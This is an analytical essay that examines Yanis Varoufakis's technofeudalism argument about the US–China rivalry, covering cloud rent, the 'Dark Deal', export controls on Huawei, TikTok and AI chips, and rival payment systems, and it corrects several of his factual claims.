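# Yanis Varoufakis on US–China rivalry over cloud capital, chips and the dollar

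## Cloud capital and the US–China trade bargain

Yanis Varoufakis is a Greek economist who was Greece's finance minister from January to July 2015, at the height of its debt crisis, and went on to lead the left-wing party MeRA25. He argues that the US–China conflict over technology, which he calls the New Cold War, is fundamentally a contest between the owners of the big American digital platforms and the owners of the big Chinese ones. He makes this argument in chapter 6 of his book *Technofeudalism* (2023) and, more briefly, in a February 2023 Project Syndicate column that the Taipei Times carried. In both, he dwells on the decades when the two countries got on. He thinks the conflict can be understood only as the breakdown of a bargain that had suited the wealthy in both countries.

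### Cloud capital and cloud rent

Capital usually means things that people make in order to produce other things for sale, such as factories, machinery and railways. Varoufakis calls this terrestrial capital. He uses the term cloud capital for networked machines, software and data that modify people's behaviour and give their owners the power to charge for access. In *The Political Economy of Technofeudalism*, his outline of the theory, he writes that the owners use it to set the pace of work in warehouses and call centres and to match buyers with sellers for a fee. They also use it to get millions of people to supply posts, photos and reviews without pay, which makes the platform more attractive to everyone else.

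His usual example is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Users train it on their tastes and come to trust it because its suggestions are good. Amazon can then steer them towards particular purchases, which it also delivers.

Varoufakis calls the fee that platforms charge sellers "cloud rent". Amazon takes up to 40 per cent of the price of a product on its site, he told New Left Review, so a manufacturer who sells a $100 kettle there may keep only $60 to cover materials, wages and other costs. The manufacturer pays because the customers are on Amazon. Varoufakis calls the owners of such platforms "cloudalists" and the platforms "cloud fiefs".

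Varoufakis uses the term "rent" rather than "profit" because he thinks competition erodes profit but not rent. Sony made a lot of money from the Walkman until imitators, and eventually Apple's iPod, took the business. A landlord in an improving neighbourhood, by contrast, gets richer when other people open shops there. On this view, Amazon is in the landlord's position. He uses "technofeudalism" to mean a system in which platforms have replaced markets and cloud rent has replaced profit as the driving force.

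Varoufakis defines rent as whatever a buyer pays above the minimum needed for the good or service to be produced. Part of Amazon's 40 per cent cut covers real costs, such as storing and delivering the kettle, so the rent must be less than the full cut. He has since acknowledged, in *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (2026), a long reply to his Marxist critics, that economists have always struggled to separate profits from rents in the data and that digital technology has made this even harder.

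### The Dark Deal

The bargain between the two countries goes back to the end of the dollar's link with gold. Under the post-war monetary system, the US government exchanged dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but only for foreign governments and central banks. Varoufakis writes as though any foreigner could claim the gold. The arrangement put little strain on US gold reserves as long as foreigners spent their dollars on American jets and refrigerators. During the 1960s, however, more dollars left the US than returned. They left through military spending, aid and investment abroad, not through a trade deficit that opened in the middle of the decade, as Varoufakis claims. American trade in goods stayed in surplus until 1971. Much as he describes, foreign holders began to doubt that there was enough gold, and on 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped the exchange.

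After that, a dollar in foreign hands was something like an IOU. Other countries that import more than they export have to obtain foreign currency to cover the gap. The United States could pay in dollars, and foreigners kept accepting them because central banks now held dollars instead of gold.

Japan became the first great Asian supplier on these terms. Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 and the later opening of the Chinese economy under Deng Xiaoping brought in a much larger one. American shops bought Chinese clothes and electronics and paid in dollars. The exporters could not spend dollars at home, so the money went into US government debt, property and financial assets. China's central bank did much of its country's buying, which Varoufakis leaves out when he speaks only of capitalists. The purchases helped finance the American government and supported asset prices, Americans kept spending,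 and the shops ordered more goods. A Chinese official once described the arrangement to Varoufakis as "our dark deal", and Varoufakis adopted the name. The official said the deal "turns on the US trade deficit, which keeps demand for our manufactures high".

Washington also limited what foreigners could buy with their dollars. It let them buy Treasury bonds, skyscrapers, golf courses, derivatives and bankrupt factories, but not Boeing, the big banks, the drug companies or the technology companies.

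Owners in both countries did well. American finance and real estate received a steady inflow of foreign money, and Chinese industrialists gained a market they could never have found at home and a safe place for the proceeds. American industrial workers lost their plants to Asia, and Varoufakis adds that Chinese money in American property drove up the price of their houses. Workers in China's coastal factories had long hours and low wages, and much of the proceeds from what they produced went into assets in New York or California. Varoufakis draws here on Michael Pettis, an economist who has long taught in Beijing. Pettis accepts that the dollar's world role is a privilege for certain Americans but calls it an "exorbitant burden" for the economy as a whole, since most Americans bear the effects of the trade deficits through unemployment, household debt or government borrowing.

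This is why Varoufakis thinks Washington had no reason to fear China's rise. The richer Chinese exporters became, the more dollars they had to invest and the more they stood to lose from any harm to the dollar. American officials could regard even the Communist Party as an ally of sorts, though an unsafe one. He argues that national security can't explain why Washington's attitude later changed, because Beijing was just as communist, and its claim to Taiwan just as firm, when Apple moved its production to China and when Washington worked to bring the country into the World Trade Organization.

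### Chinese platforms become banks

Varoufakis's answer begins with the crash of 2008. Beijing responded with an enormous building programme, which local authorities financed with loans against land. In the book he writes that investment rose from around 30 per cent of national income to more than 50, while in the Taipei Times column he gives the later figure as about 50. Both of the book's figures are wrong. China's official accounts put investment at roughly 40 per cent of GDP before the crash and about 47 per cent at its peak around 2011. The increase still added a great deal to world demand when Europe and America were cutting back, so the correction does not seriously weaken his argument. But it makes the change in 2008 look less sharp than he suggests, since China was already investing at a remarkable rate.

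In his account, part of this money built up Chinese cloud capital, much as the Federal Reserve's money built up Silicon Valley's. He names a "Big Five": Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ping An and JD.com. He asks Western readers, who tend to think of these companies as copies of Google or Amazon, to imagine a single application that combines Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp, Amazon, Netflix, Uber, PayPal and every Wall Street bank's app, which is roughly what Tencent's WeChat offers. WeChat carried 38 billion messages on one day in January 2023. Its users could send money to anyone in China without leaving the conversation, even from abroad if they had a yuan account at a Chinese bank.

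Varoufakis calls this merger of platforms with payments and banking "cloud finance", and he thinks it gave Chinese owners an advantage that their American rivals could not match. A company that sees both what people talk about and what they pay for knows far more about them than one that sees only one of the two. In America the banks obstructed the merger, so Silicon Valley had to court them through partnerships, such as Google's billion-dollar investment in a cloud-computing agreement with the Chicago exchange operator CME. Chinese bankers could not block it because they took orders from the Party.

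China's cloudalists seem to hold power only as long as the government allows it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are a new ruling class. Varoufakis recounts in a note to the chapter that the authorities pressed Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, to step down from the company and later made him give up control of Ant Group, its financial affiliate. In the New Left Review interview, Varoufakis has since argued that Westerners overestimate the state's role in China and underestimate it at home, and he reports that much of the bold thinking he met in China came from private business. He may be right, but if the Party can decide how far cloud finance goes, the explanation should include the Party's aims as well as the platform owners' rents.

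In *Q&A on Technofeudalism* (2024), Varoufakis told the Italian journalist Lorenzo Tecleme that only the United States and China have produced cloud capital on a large scale, and that the New Cold War is "a clash of two technofeudal systems".

### A ton of aluminium and a TikTok advertisement

Varoufakis uses a comparison, which appears in both the book and the column, to explain why a Chinese platform should threaten a bargain that Chinese factories had kept going. One Chinese company earns dollars by shipping a ton of aluminium from Shanghai to Los Angeles. Another, ByteDance, earns dollars by showing advertisements to American users of its video app, TikTok. He argues that only the aluminium dollars depend on the Dark Deal.

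Some invented round numbers illustrate his point. Suppose a ton of aluminium sells for $2,500, and the electricity, bauxite, labour and freight cost $2,250. The smelter makes a $250 profit, and to make another $250 it has to produce and ship another ton. Now suppose American firms pay TikTok $2,500 for extra advertising. The servers and software are already running, so the extra cost may be $25. TikTok keeps $2,475, roughly the smelter's profit on ten tons, without shipping any goods.

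Varoufakis concludes from this that TikTok can collect its American rents without relying on either the trade deficit or the dollar's supremacy, but that does not follow. Suppose TikTok's American subsidiary takes the $2,500, spends $1,000 on American staff and data centres, pays its Chinese parent $500 to use the software, and books the remaining $1,000 as profit. The $500 is an American import of services and widens the trade deficit just as a shipment of metal would. The $1,000 profit counts as income on a foreign investment, which falls outside the trade balance but inside the current account, the broader measure that adds investment income to trade. In total, $1,500 is recorded as payments from the United States to a foreign owner. If the subsidiary keeps its profit in America, statisticians record it as paid to the parent and then reinvested, which is the last step of the Dark Deal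 on a small scale.

The claim that the aluminium can't be sold without an existing trade deficit also reverses cause and effect, because the sale helps create the deficit. Selling either the aluminium or the advertisement requires an American buyer with dollars and a Chinese seller willing to accept them.

Varoufakis comes close to conceding this. Shortly after the comparison, he asks what else the Chinese cloudalists could do with all the dollars they earned in rent. ByteDance has to find a use for its $1,500, just as the smelter did for its dollars. Varoufakis also allows that the Dark Deal was in no immediate danger while the dollar remained the IOU that gave wealthy foreigners access to American property.

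Two points hold up. The first is the low cost of each additional sale, which lets a platform that dominates its home market enter a foreign one cheaply and keep most of the revenue it earns there. Building the platform is still expensive. In his 2026 reply, Varoufakis stresses that building a platform and recruiting its users takes far larger sums than an electricity grid once did, and that latecomers may have to spend several times what the pioneers spent. The second point is that a video, unlike a ship's cargo, can't be held up at a port or taxed by a tariff. Governments can still restrict platforms in other ways, as Washington did when it forced a restructuring of TikTok's American business.

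So platforms let Chinese owners keep more of each dollar they earn, and they deprive the US of one familiar policy tool, but those owners still depend on the dollar. To end that dependence, they would need to be paid in another currency through channels that Washington does not control. Varoufakis's example does not show this happening, because TikTok earns dollars in America, while WeChat moves yuan, mostly between people in China. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is also not among his Big Five. His argument needs one system that both earns revenue and handles yuan payments abroad, and the comparison with aluminium does not provide one.

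### Is it still capitalism?

Most of the dispute over the book has been about its subtitle, *What Killed Capitalism*. The headline of Andrea Komlosy's review in the German magazine *Surplus* (*Rezension*, 2026) calls the book a strong diagnosis with the wrong concept. The objection, according to the summary beneath the headline, is that there are data centres and profits behind the cloud. Amazon and Google buy machines, hire engineers and expect a return, as Ford did.

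Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, had made the same case in more detail. He argues that Google can be treated as "a regular capitalist firm" if it produces search results and needs huge investments to do so. Varoufakis replies that a search result is not a commodity in Marx's sense, which covers only things produced for exchange on a market, because nobody pays for a search. He accepts that Amazon sells a commodity when it rents out server space, and that OpenAI does when it sells subscriptions. But when a company uses the same sort of machine to answer questions for free and win users' trust, he argues, the machine produces only influence over those users. The owner's income from it is then a share of the value created by other firms' workers.

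This depends on what we think Google sells. It gives away search results and sells the advertisements next to them to firms, and those advertisements look very much like commodities in Marx's sense. Varoufakis sees the difficulty, since broadcasters also gave away programmes to sell their audience's attention. He answers that a television set never held a conversation with the viewer, whereas Alexa learns from each exchange and adjusts. That is a real difference in what the machines can do to people, but it doesn't settle whether the advertising money is profit or rent. By his own test, that depends on whether competitors can take the money away.

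In the book he has his late father put exactly that to him: look how TikTok drained Facebook's users. Varoufakis answers that TikTok did not win by being cheaper or better. It offered a different place to go, as one lord might draw peasants from another's land, and he calls this rivalry between fiefs rather than market competition. I̶t̶ ̶

works better as an account of users, who pay nothing on either platform, than of advertisers, who can compare what each one charges. Against that he cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that a business with as little as a tenth of its revenue coming through Google can hardly afford to leave. How much of Big Tech's income is rent then comes down to how costly it is to leave, and that will differ from one platform to the next.

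Boris Kagarlitsky (2026), in *Yanis Varoufakis's 'Technofeudalism'*, objects on different grounds. Writing from a Russian penal colony, where he is serving five years for opposing the war on Ukraine, he agrees with nearly all of Varoufakis's economic analysis, including the rise of China and the United States as rival cloud powers, but rejects the word "feudalism". Medieval lords took labour and produce directly from peasants, on land that king, lord and village all had rights over. Rent became typical only as that order was giving way to a bourgeois one, so on this reading an economy based on rent is a poor match for feudalism.

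Varoufakis is now less insistent on the label "technofeudal" than his subtitle suggests. He denies that he ever meant a return to the Middle Ages, and he writes that calling the present system capitalist or technofeudal is "a matter of judgement, not calculation", and that both choices are defensible. He still prefers "technofeudal" because he thinks it makes people notice the change.

Varoufakis's argument about China does not depend on his claim that capitalism has ended. A Washington Post reviewer, in *It's hard to read this book and deny its power* (2024), found the account of the New Cold War compelling but was not convinced by that claim. Even if "cloud rent" is simply platform profit, American companies still have foreign earnings to defend, Chinese companies still have a cheap way into foreign markets, and a Chinese payment network would still worry the people who run the American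 one. The argument does need a division of interests inside China, between exporters who depend on the American trade deficit and platform owners who could manage without it. Varoufakis expects Beijing to side with the platforms under enough American pressure, and capitalist countries have had to make a similar choice before, between their exporters and their financiers.

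## Why Washington restricted Huawei, TikTok and chips

In Varoufakis's account, American pressure on Beijing began on 15 May 2019, when President Trump issued a decree that in effect stopped Google from letting Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, use its Android operating system. Varoufakis describes this as evicting Huawei from Google's cloud fief. Washington also told European governments to suspend plans to use Huawei in their new 5G mobile networks. He also cites a near-total ban on ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, and an attempt to "Americanise" TikTok by barring new downloads from American app stores. President Biden followed on 7 October 2022 with controls on advanced chips, which Varoufakis calls "total economic war".

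Varoufakis sees the restrictions on Huawei, TikTok and chips as one campaign. In his account, Chinese platforms were eroding America's share of the Dark Deal's benefits, and Trump wanted to recover it. Biden wanted to cripple Chinese cloud finance before it could rival Wall Street and Silicon Valley. Varoufakis thinks this danger became urgent after the US froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

Trump's order of 15 May did not name Huawei or any other company. The damage to Huawei came from a Commerce Department decision, announced the same day, to add it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence. The department cited alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. Huawei could still use the basic version of Android, which is free to everyone, but its new phones lost Google's app store, maps and email. Few Europeans wanted a phone without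 them.

A year earlier, in April 2018, the Commerce Department had barred American firms from supplying ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE nearly shut down. Trump then spoke to Xi Jinping and lifted the ban within three months, in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. The decision to spare ZTE suggests that Washington's aim was not to destroy Chinese technology companies. American courts blocked the 2020 ban on TikTok downloads before it took effect, and Biden withdrew it. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the country.

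Huawei and ZTE are also awkward examples of cloud capital, because they mostly sell masts, switches and handsets. That makes them terrestrial capitalists in Varoufakis's terms, and neither belongs to his Big Five.

### Was security a pretext?

Varoufakis argues that Washington was using a pretext, since Communist rule in China and Beijing's claim to Taiwan both long predated Washington's change of mind. He concludes that the New Cold War has little politics behind it, "just naked technofeudal class interests".

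Some of the security concerns developed gradually, so they can't be dismissed on the grounds that a constant can't explain a change. The House Intelligence Committee advised American companies not to buy from Huawei or ZTE in 2012, when, on Varoufakis's account, Washington had no reason to feel threatened by China. In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese organisations over supercomputers that it believed were being used in nuclear weapons work. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had built its machines with American processors. At the time, Chinese mobile payments were still small abroad and the Dark Deal was working well.

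Varoufakis also compares Trump's measures with the Plaza Accord of September 1985, in which five rich countries agreed to push down the dollar. He writes on one page that the accord forced Japan to devalue the yen, but on the next he correctly says that the yen rose. It went from about 240 to the dollar to about 155 a year later, which made Japanese exports more expensive. He blames the accord for a slump from which he says Japan never truly recovered. That slump began only after 1990, when a bubble in land and shares burst. The accord contributed to the slump, since the Bank of Japan cut interest rates to soften the effect of the strong yen and cheap credit fed the bubble. But the West German mark also rose steeply after 1985, and West Germany had no such slump.

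Another Japanese case would have been a better example for Varoufakis. In 1987 Fujitsu dropped its attempt to buy Fairchild, a Californian chipmaker, after officials in Washington objected on security grounds. Japan was an ally, and Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company. The objection looks very much like commercial rivalry presented as a security concern, and no cloud capital was involved.

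China, unlike Japan, did not give way. Varoufakis says this is because China hosts no American bases, does not depend on American protection and had its own technology companies to fall back on. Huawei launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, within three months of the Entity List decision.

### What the October 2022 rules covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set two tests for an advanced chip. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Its processing power, calculated by multiplying the number of bits in each operation by the trillions of operations it can perform in a second, also had to be at least 4,800. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, narrowly passed both tests,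 while phone and laptop processors fell far short.

Nvidia soon sold China a version of the A100 with a slower connection, which the rule did not cover. The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test.

A second group of controls dealt with factories. Sellers now needed a licence to supply a Chinese plant if it made any of three kinds of chip:

- processors with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller and the three-dimensional transistors usual at that size
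- working memory (DRAM) with features of 18 nanometres or smaller
- storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more

The Bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants and would judge those for multinational-owned plants case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such plants, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

American export controls can apply to foreign companies' products if they are made with American technology. Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and has it made in Taiwan. If the Taiwanese plant uses American machines or software, the chip can fall under American law even if no American company takes part in the sale, and the plant would then need Washington's permission to ship it to China. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses some American equipment. Varoufakis is roughly right about the effect when he describes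 the ban as covering foreign companies that wanted to do business with American ones, but he misstates the legal mechanism.

Whether or not "total economic war" is a fair name for the export controls, the Bureau's term, "targeted updates", is too modest. It appears in the announcement *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) called the controls "enormous", expected them to damage three Chinese industries and said this "was clearly the point". The rule also describes China's ability to make advanced chips at home as contrary to American interests, which goes well beyond keeping particular chips out of particular weapons.

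The restrictions could accurately be called an economic war on advanced chipmaking, but most trade carried on. The Bureau expected the new chip rules to lead to about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and it gave factories in China temporary permission to keep making certain parts for use elsewhere. American trade in goods with China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022.

### Weapons, AI and rivalry between states

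The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip restrictions by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. The bureau also argued that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, had made it hard to tell who would end up using a chip.

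The rule subjected 28 Chinese organisations to its widest restrictions on foreign-made goods. They include seven national supercomputing centres, universities with military ties, the camera maker Dahua and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The list omits ByteDance and all of Varoufakis's Big Five, which is strange if the rule was an attack on cloud finance.

The technical limits don't fit the payments theory either. WeChat was handling payments for hundreds of millions of people years before Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so its payment system can't depend on chips of that kind. Washington could also target payment apps directly. In January 2021 Trump signed an order against transactions with Alipay and WeChat Pay, the two largest Chinese payment apps, though Biden revoked it that June. Varoufakis could reply that the danger became serious only after the freeze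 of Russian reserves, but then the obvious response would have been a new order against the payment apps, and Biden did not issue one in October 2022.

The limits fit AI much better than payments. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so the speed of the connection mattered as much as the speed of the chip. A developer with slower chips needs more of them, more electricity and more time. Three weeks before the rules came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Varoufakis is right that the limits also hold back Chinese cloud capital, since the systems that choose videos on ByteDance's apps or products on Alibaba's need powerful chips. But that effect doesn't show that Washington was targeting payments.

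In a 2023 article on what they call state platform capitalism, Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler argue that the US and Chinese governments mobilise their own platform companies for geopolitical and economic ends, while the companies come to depend on their home state. They agree with Varoufakis that the conflict is partly over control of platforms, but differ with him over whether governments are using platform owners or platform owners are using governments. The best evidence on that question comes from cases in which a government and its platform owners wanted different things.

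### Do American owners have one interest?

Varoufakis presents the Huawei ban as an eviction from Google's fief, but Google did not want to lose Huawei. Every Huawei phone with Google's app store on it brought Google customers, and the Financial Times reported in June 2019 that the company was lobbying for an exemption. Google argued that Huawei would otherwise produce its own version of Android, which would be easier to hack, but the US government overruled the company.

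Nvidia had more success. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard against the decision, and the administration reversed it in July after he met Trump. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent share. The H200 has more than three times the processing power allowed under the 2022 rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees the Bureau, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

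Other American companies took the opposite position. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued publicly for tighter controls. In 2025, Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill that would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, and Nvidia opposed it. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act.

This split suggests a better version of Varoufakis's theory. Nvidia sells chips for a price, so by his own definitions it is closer to a terrestrial capitalist than to a cloudalist, and it wants as many customers as possible. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, so they gain if chips are plentiful at home and scarce for their rivals. In this version, the cloudalists want the controls for roughly the reason he gives. But they lost to a supplier in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they make policy. Apple complicates the theory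 further, because it builds most of its phones in China and collects cloud rent in both countries by taking a cut of app sales.

### Owners and the Party in China

The Chinese state has overruled its platform owners much more brutally. In October 2020 Jack Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, which was about to raise a record $34 billion or so. They objected that Ant arranged huge numbers of loans through its payment app and left nearly all of the risk with the banks. They then made Ant separate its payments from its lending. According to Varoufakis, China's advantage over Silicon Valley rests on merging the two, so Beijing was partly undoing this merger while Washington was supposedly trying to stop it.

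Varoufakis writes that Chinese officials were reluctant to rely on cloud finance because it threatened exporters' profits, and that Biden's chip ban changed their minds by making them choose between the Dark Deal and "the technological Dark Ages". Beijing has indeed been kinder to platform owners since 2022. But when Xi met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, the founders of Huawei and the carmaker BYD spoke, while Ma attended without speaking. Beijing also set up a fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, to invest in the chip industry. Under American pressure, the Party seems to have sided with manufacturers of advanced hardware at least as much as with cloudalists.

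### TikTok and chip rules in late 2026

TikTok's American business changed hands in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, together took 45 per cent of a new company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The new company handles data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing American entities keep advertising and e-commerce, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). The cloud rent comes from advertising and e-commerce, so if Washington wanted to stop a Chinese owner from collecting it, the deal transferred the wrong half of the business.

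The TikTok deal doesn't support the security explanation very well either. Gordon (2026) writes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the outcome looks a lot like a plan ByteDance itself proposed years earlier. Senator Edward Markey, who thinks the security risk is real, complained in a May letter to the new company that it had disclosed little about its safeguards (Markey (2026) had also called the original law rushed). Mike Masnick is harsher in the Techdirt collection *bytedance*, by Masnick, Bode and Gellis. He points out that users never had to switch to a new app, and that the alarm faded once Trump had handed control to some of his friends. That would make security a pretext, as Varoufakis says, but for favouring particular investors, a much smaller aim than defending the rents of a class.

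Washington tightened the chip rules in November 2026. Chinese companies had found that they could rent American chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires operators to have a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters or parent in the United States.

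That exception is probably the best evidence in the rules for Varoufakis's argument. An American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and the exporter only has to report it, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for permission. The official reason for adding countries to the rules is the risk that chips will end up in China, and Washington can monitor American companies more easily. But the rule still gives those companies an advantage over every local rival.

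Varoufakis might also take an interest in who wrote the rule. The Bureau stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, which looks after the dollar. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". But the published terms concern computing power and chip production, and the quarrel over Nvidia offers a simpler explanation for who wrote them. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported divisions within the administration over the company's foreign sales, and the Bureau's chief had reportedly been hurrying those sales along. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the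 week before, in a scandal that increased fears of Chinese access to its chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Officials who wanted tighter rules therefore had a reason to bypass the Bureau and a good opportunity to do so.

### Did the controls strengthen China's chip industry?

Varoufakis predicted in 2023 that the chip ban would slow China in the short term but strengthen its cloud capital in the long term. He expected the gain to come through payments, with Beijing backing cloud finance and foreign businesses opening yuan accounts to avoid American sanctions. The prediction has been fairly accurate for chips themselves, though the mechanism was different.

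In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made at roughly 7 nanometres, well beyond what the American rules were meant to let Chinese plants produce. Huawei now also sells AI chips, linking many together to make up for the weakness of each one. The controls helped it find buyers. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, partly because Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20s that Washington had agreed to sell. China's total chip output rose from 324 billion units in 2022 to 451 billion in 2024, but this total is a poor measure of progress in advanced chips because it counts a cheap washing-machine chip the same as an AI processor.

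Some of China's push to make its own chips would have happened without the US controls. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal the following year. The controls did change the behaviour of Chinese customers, who had preferred foreign chips as long as they could get them.

However, the short-term setback to China's chipmaking has lasted a long time. SMIC still can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. SMIC therefore has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Reuters reported in December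 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, with working chips expected in 2028 at the earliest. Meanwhile, Chinese companies still wanted to use the American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, so Washington wrote a new rule about those chips.

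## The dollar, the digital yuan and rival payment systems

Varoufakis's explanation of the October 2022 chip controls depends on a threat to the dollar. He thinks money had begun to move from the dollar payments system to a Chinese one, and that Biden acted before the Chinese system grew too big to stop. But a country can give up the dollar for some purposes and keep it for others. Four activities matter here:

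- Banks send each other payment instructions, mostly through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that belongs to its member banks. SWIFT carries messages and no money.
- Banks clear and settle payments, which means working out what each one owes and then moving the money between accounts. For large dollar payments they use two American systems, CHIPS and Fedwire. For cross-border yuan payments they can use CIPS, which China opened in 2015.
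- Exporters and their customers choose a currency for the invoice.
- Central banks hold foreign assets as reserves, so that they can support their currency or pay for imports in a crisis.

In 2023, some Indian refiners paid for Russian oil in Emirati dirhams, while India's central bank still held much of its reserves in dollars.

Varoufakis writes that Washington has the final word on who may use SWIFT, which is legally wrong but roughly right about the balance of power. SWIFT is subject to Belgian and EU law, and it disconnected seven Russian banks in March 2022 because the EU ordered it to. In November 2018, however, it suspended several Iranian banks under American pressure while the EU was trying to keep trade with Iran going.

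### Who wants the dollar to lose its place?

Varoufakis does not claim that China set out to overthrow the dollar. The Dark Deal gave Chinese exporters American customers and a safe place for their profits, and he argues that German industrialists, Saudi sheikhs and Dutch exporters benefit in the same way. He thinks the only governments that have truly wanted the dollar to fall are those that Washington has tried to remove or isolate, such as Iran, Venezuela, Cuba and, since 2022, Russia.

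He uses this to explain why the euro area has no common treasury. If the euro area issued large amounts of joint debt, Chinese exporters could put their savings there instead of in US government bonds. America would then struggle to finance the trade deficit that lets it buy German and Dutch goods. Joint debt may well have this effect, but it is doubtful that this was the motive for opposing it, since German politicians who did so talked mostly about their taxpayers having to cover other countries' borrowing.

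In *The End of the U.S. Dollar?* (2026), a discussion with the American Marxist economist Wolff, Varoufakis said the Gulf monarchies had promised to invest $1.8 trillion in the United States by the end of 2027 and to buy about $1 trillion of weapons. The war with Iran, he said, then cut off their income from oil and tourism. The US Treasury later announced a $20 billion swap line, which lets foreign central banks borrow dollars against their own currency. Varoufakis thinks this was meant to calm Wall Street, since the Gulf states already had $1.7 trillion in cash. He is right that American markets depend on new foreign money as well as on foreigners' existing investments. But the pledges came to more than a year's output of all the Gulf monarchies, so much of that money was never likely to arrive.

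### How Jürgen pays Xiu

Varoufakis invents three business owners to show what China's alternative could do. Jürgen buys raw materials from Xiu in Guangzhou, makes them into ship propellers in Hamburg, and sells the propellers to Ai, who owns a shipyard near Shanghai.

In the book, Jürgen's payment to Xiu goes from his bank to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and then to the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB converts the euros into dollars and sends them through an American-controlled circuit to the People's Bank of China. The People's Bank converts the dollars into yuan and passes them to Xiu's bank. Each private bank and go-between takes a cut.

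In practice, a payment from Germany to China normally passes through banks in New York, where American sanctions can stop it, only if the invoice is in dollars. Suppose Jürgen owes Xiu 800,000 yuan and a euro buys eight yuan. Jürgen's bank takes €100,000 plus a fee from his account and sends a SWIFT message to a Chinese bank where it keeps a yuan account, and that bank pays Xiu's bank. If the invoice is in euros, Jürgen's bank can pay a bank in Frankfurt that holds a euro account for Xiu's bank, and Xiu's bank changes the money into yuan. The ECB helps run the system through which euro-area banks pay one another, but it does not change customers' money into dollars.

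Jürgen's bank may still use dollars to replace the yuan it sold him. Selling euros for dollars and then dollars for yuan may be cheaper than trading euros for yuan directly, because the dollar markets are bigger. The dollar was on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. But a bank makes such trades in bulk for many customers, and Jürgen's own payment does not have to reach an American bank. Varoufakis was still overstating the dollar's role in the interview on which BitcoinEthereumNews based *America’s Stablecoin Gamble Could Be China’s Big Opportunity*, where he said that to send money anywhere "you have to go through the dollar system".

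In Varoufakis's digital version, Jürgen opens an app and sends digital yuan, which Xiu receives instantly and for free. This would remove the SWIFT message and the banks in the middle, but Jürgen earns euros, so someone still has to sell him yuan. If the exchange costs half a per cent, he pays €500 on his €100,000, far more than a typical transfer fee.

The example is more convincing when it includes Ai. If Ai pays Jürgen three million digital yuan for propellers, Jürgen can send 800,000 of them to Xiu without exchanging currency. But he still has 2.2 million yuan left, and his German workers expect euros. He must either sell the yuan or find something Chinese to buy with them.

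Chinese commercial banks have always provided most digital yuan wallets, so the currency does not cut out the bankers, contrary to what Varoufakis believes. Since January 2026 the banks have also paid interest on the balances, which the central bank now treats as the banks' own liabilities. For the user, a digital yuan has become much like an ordinary bank deposit.

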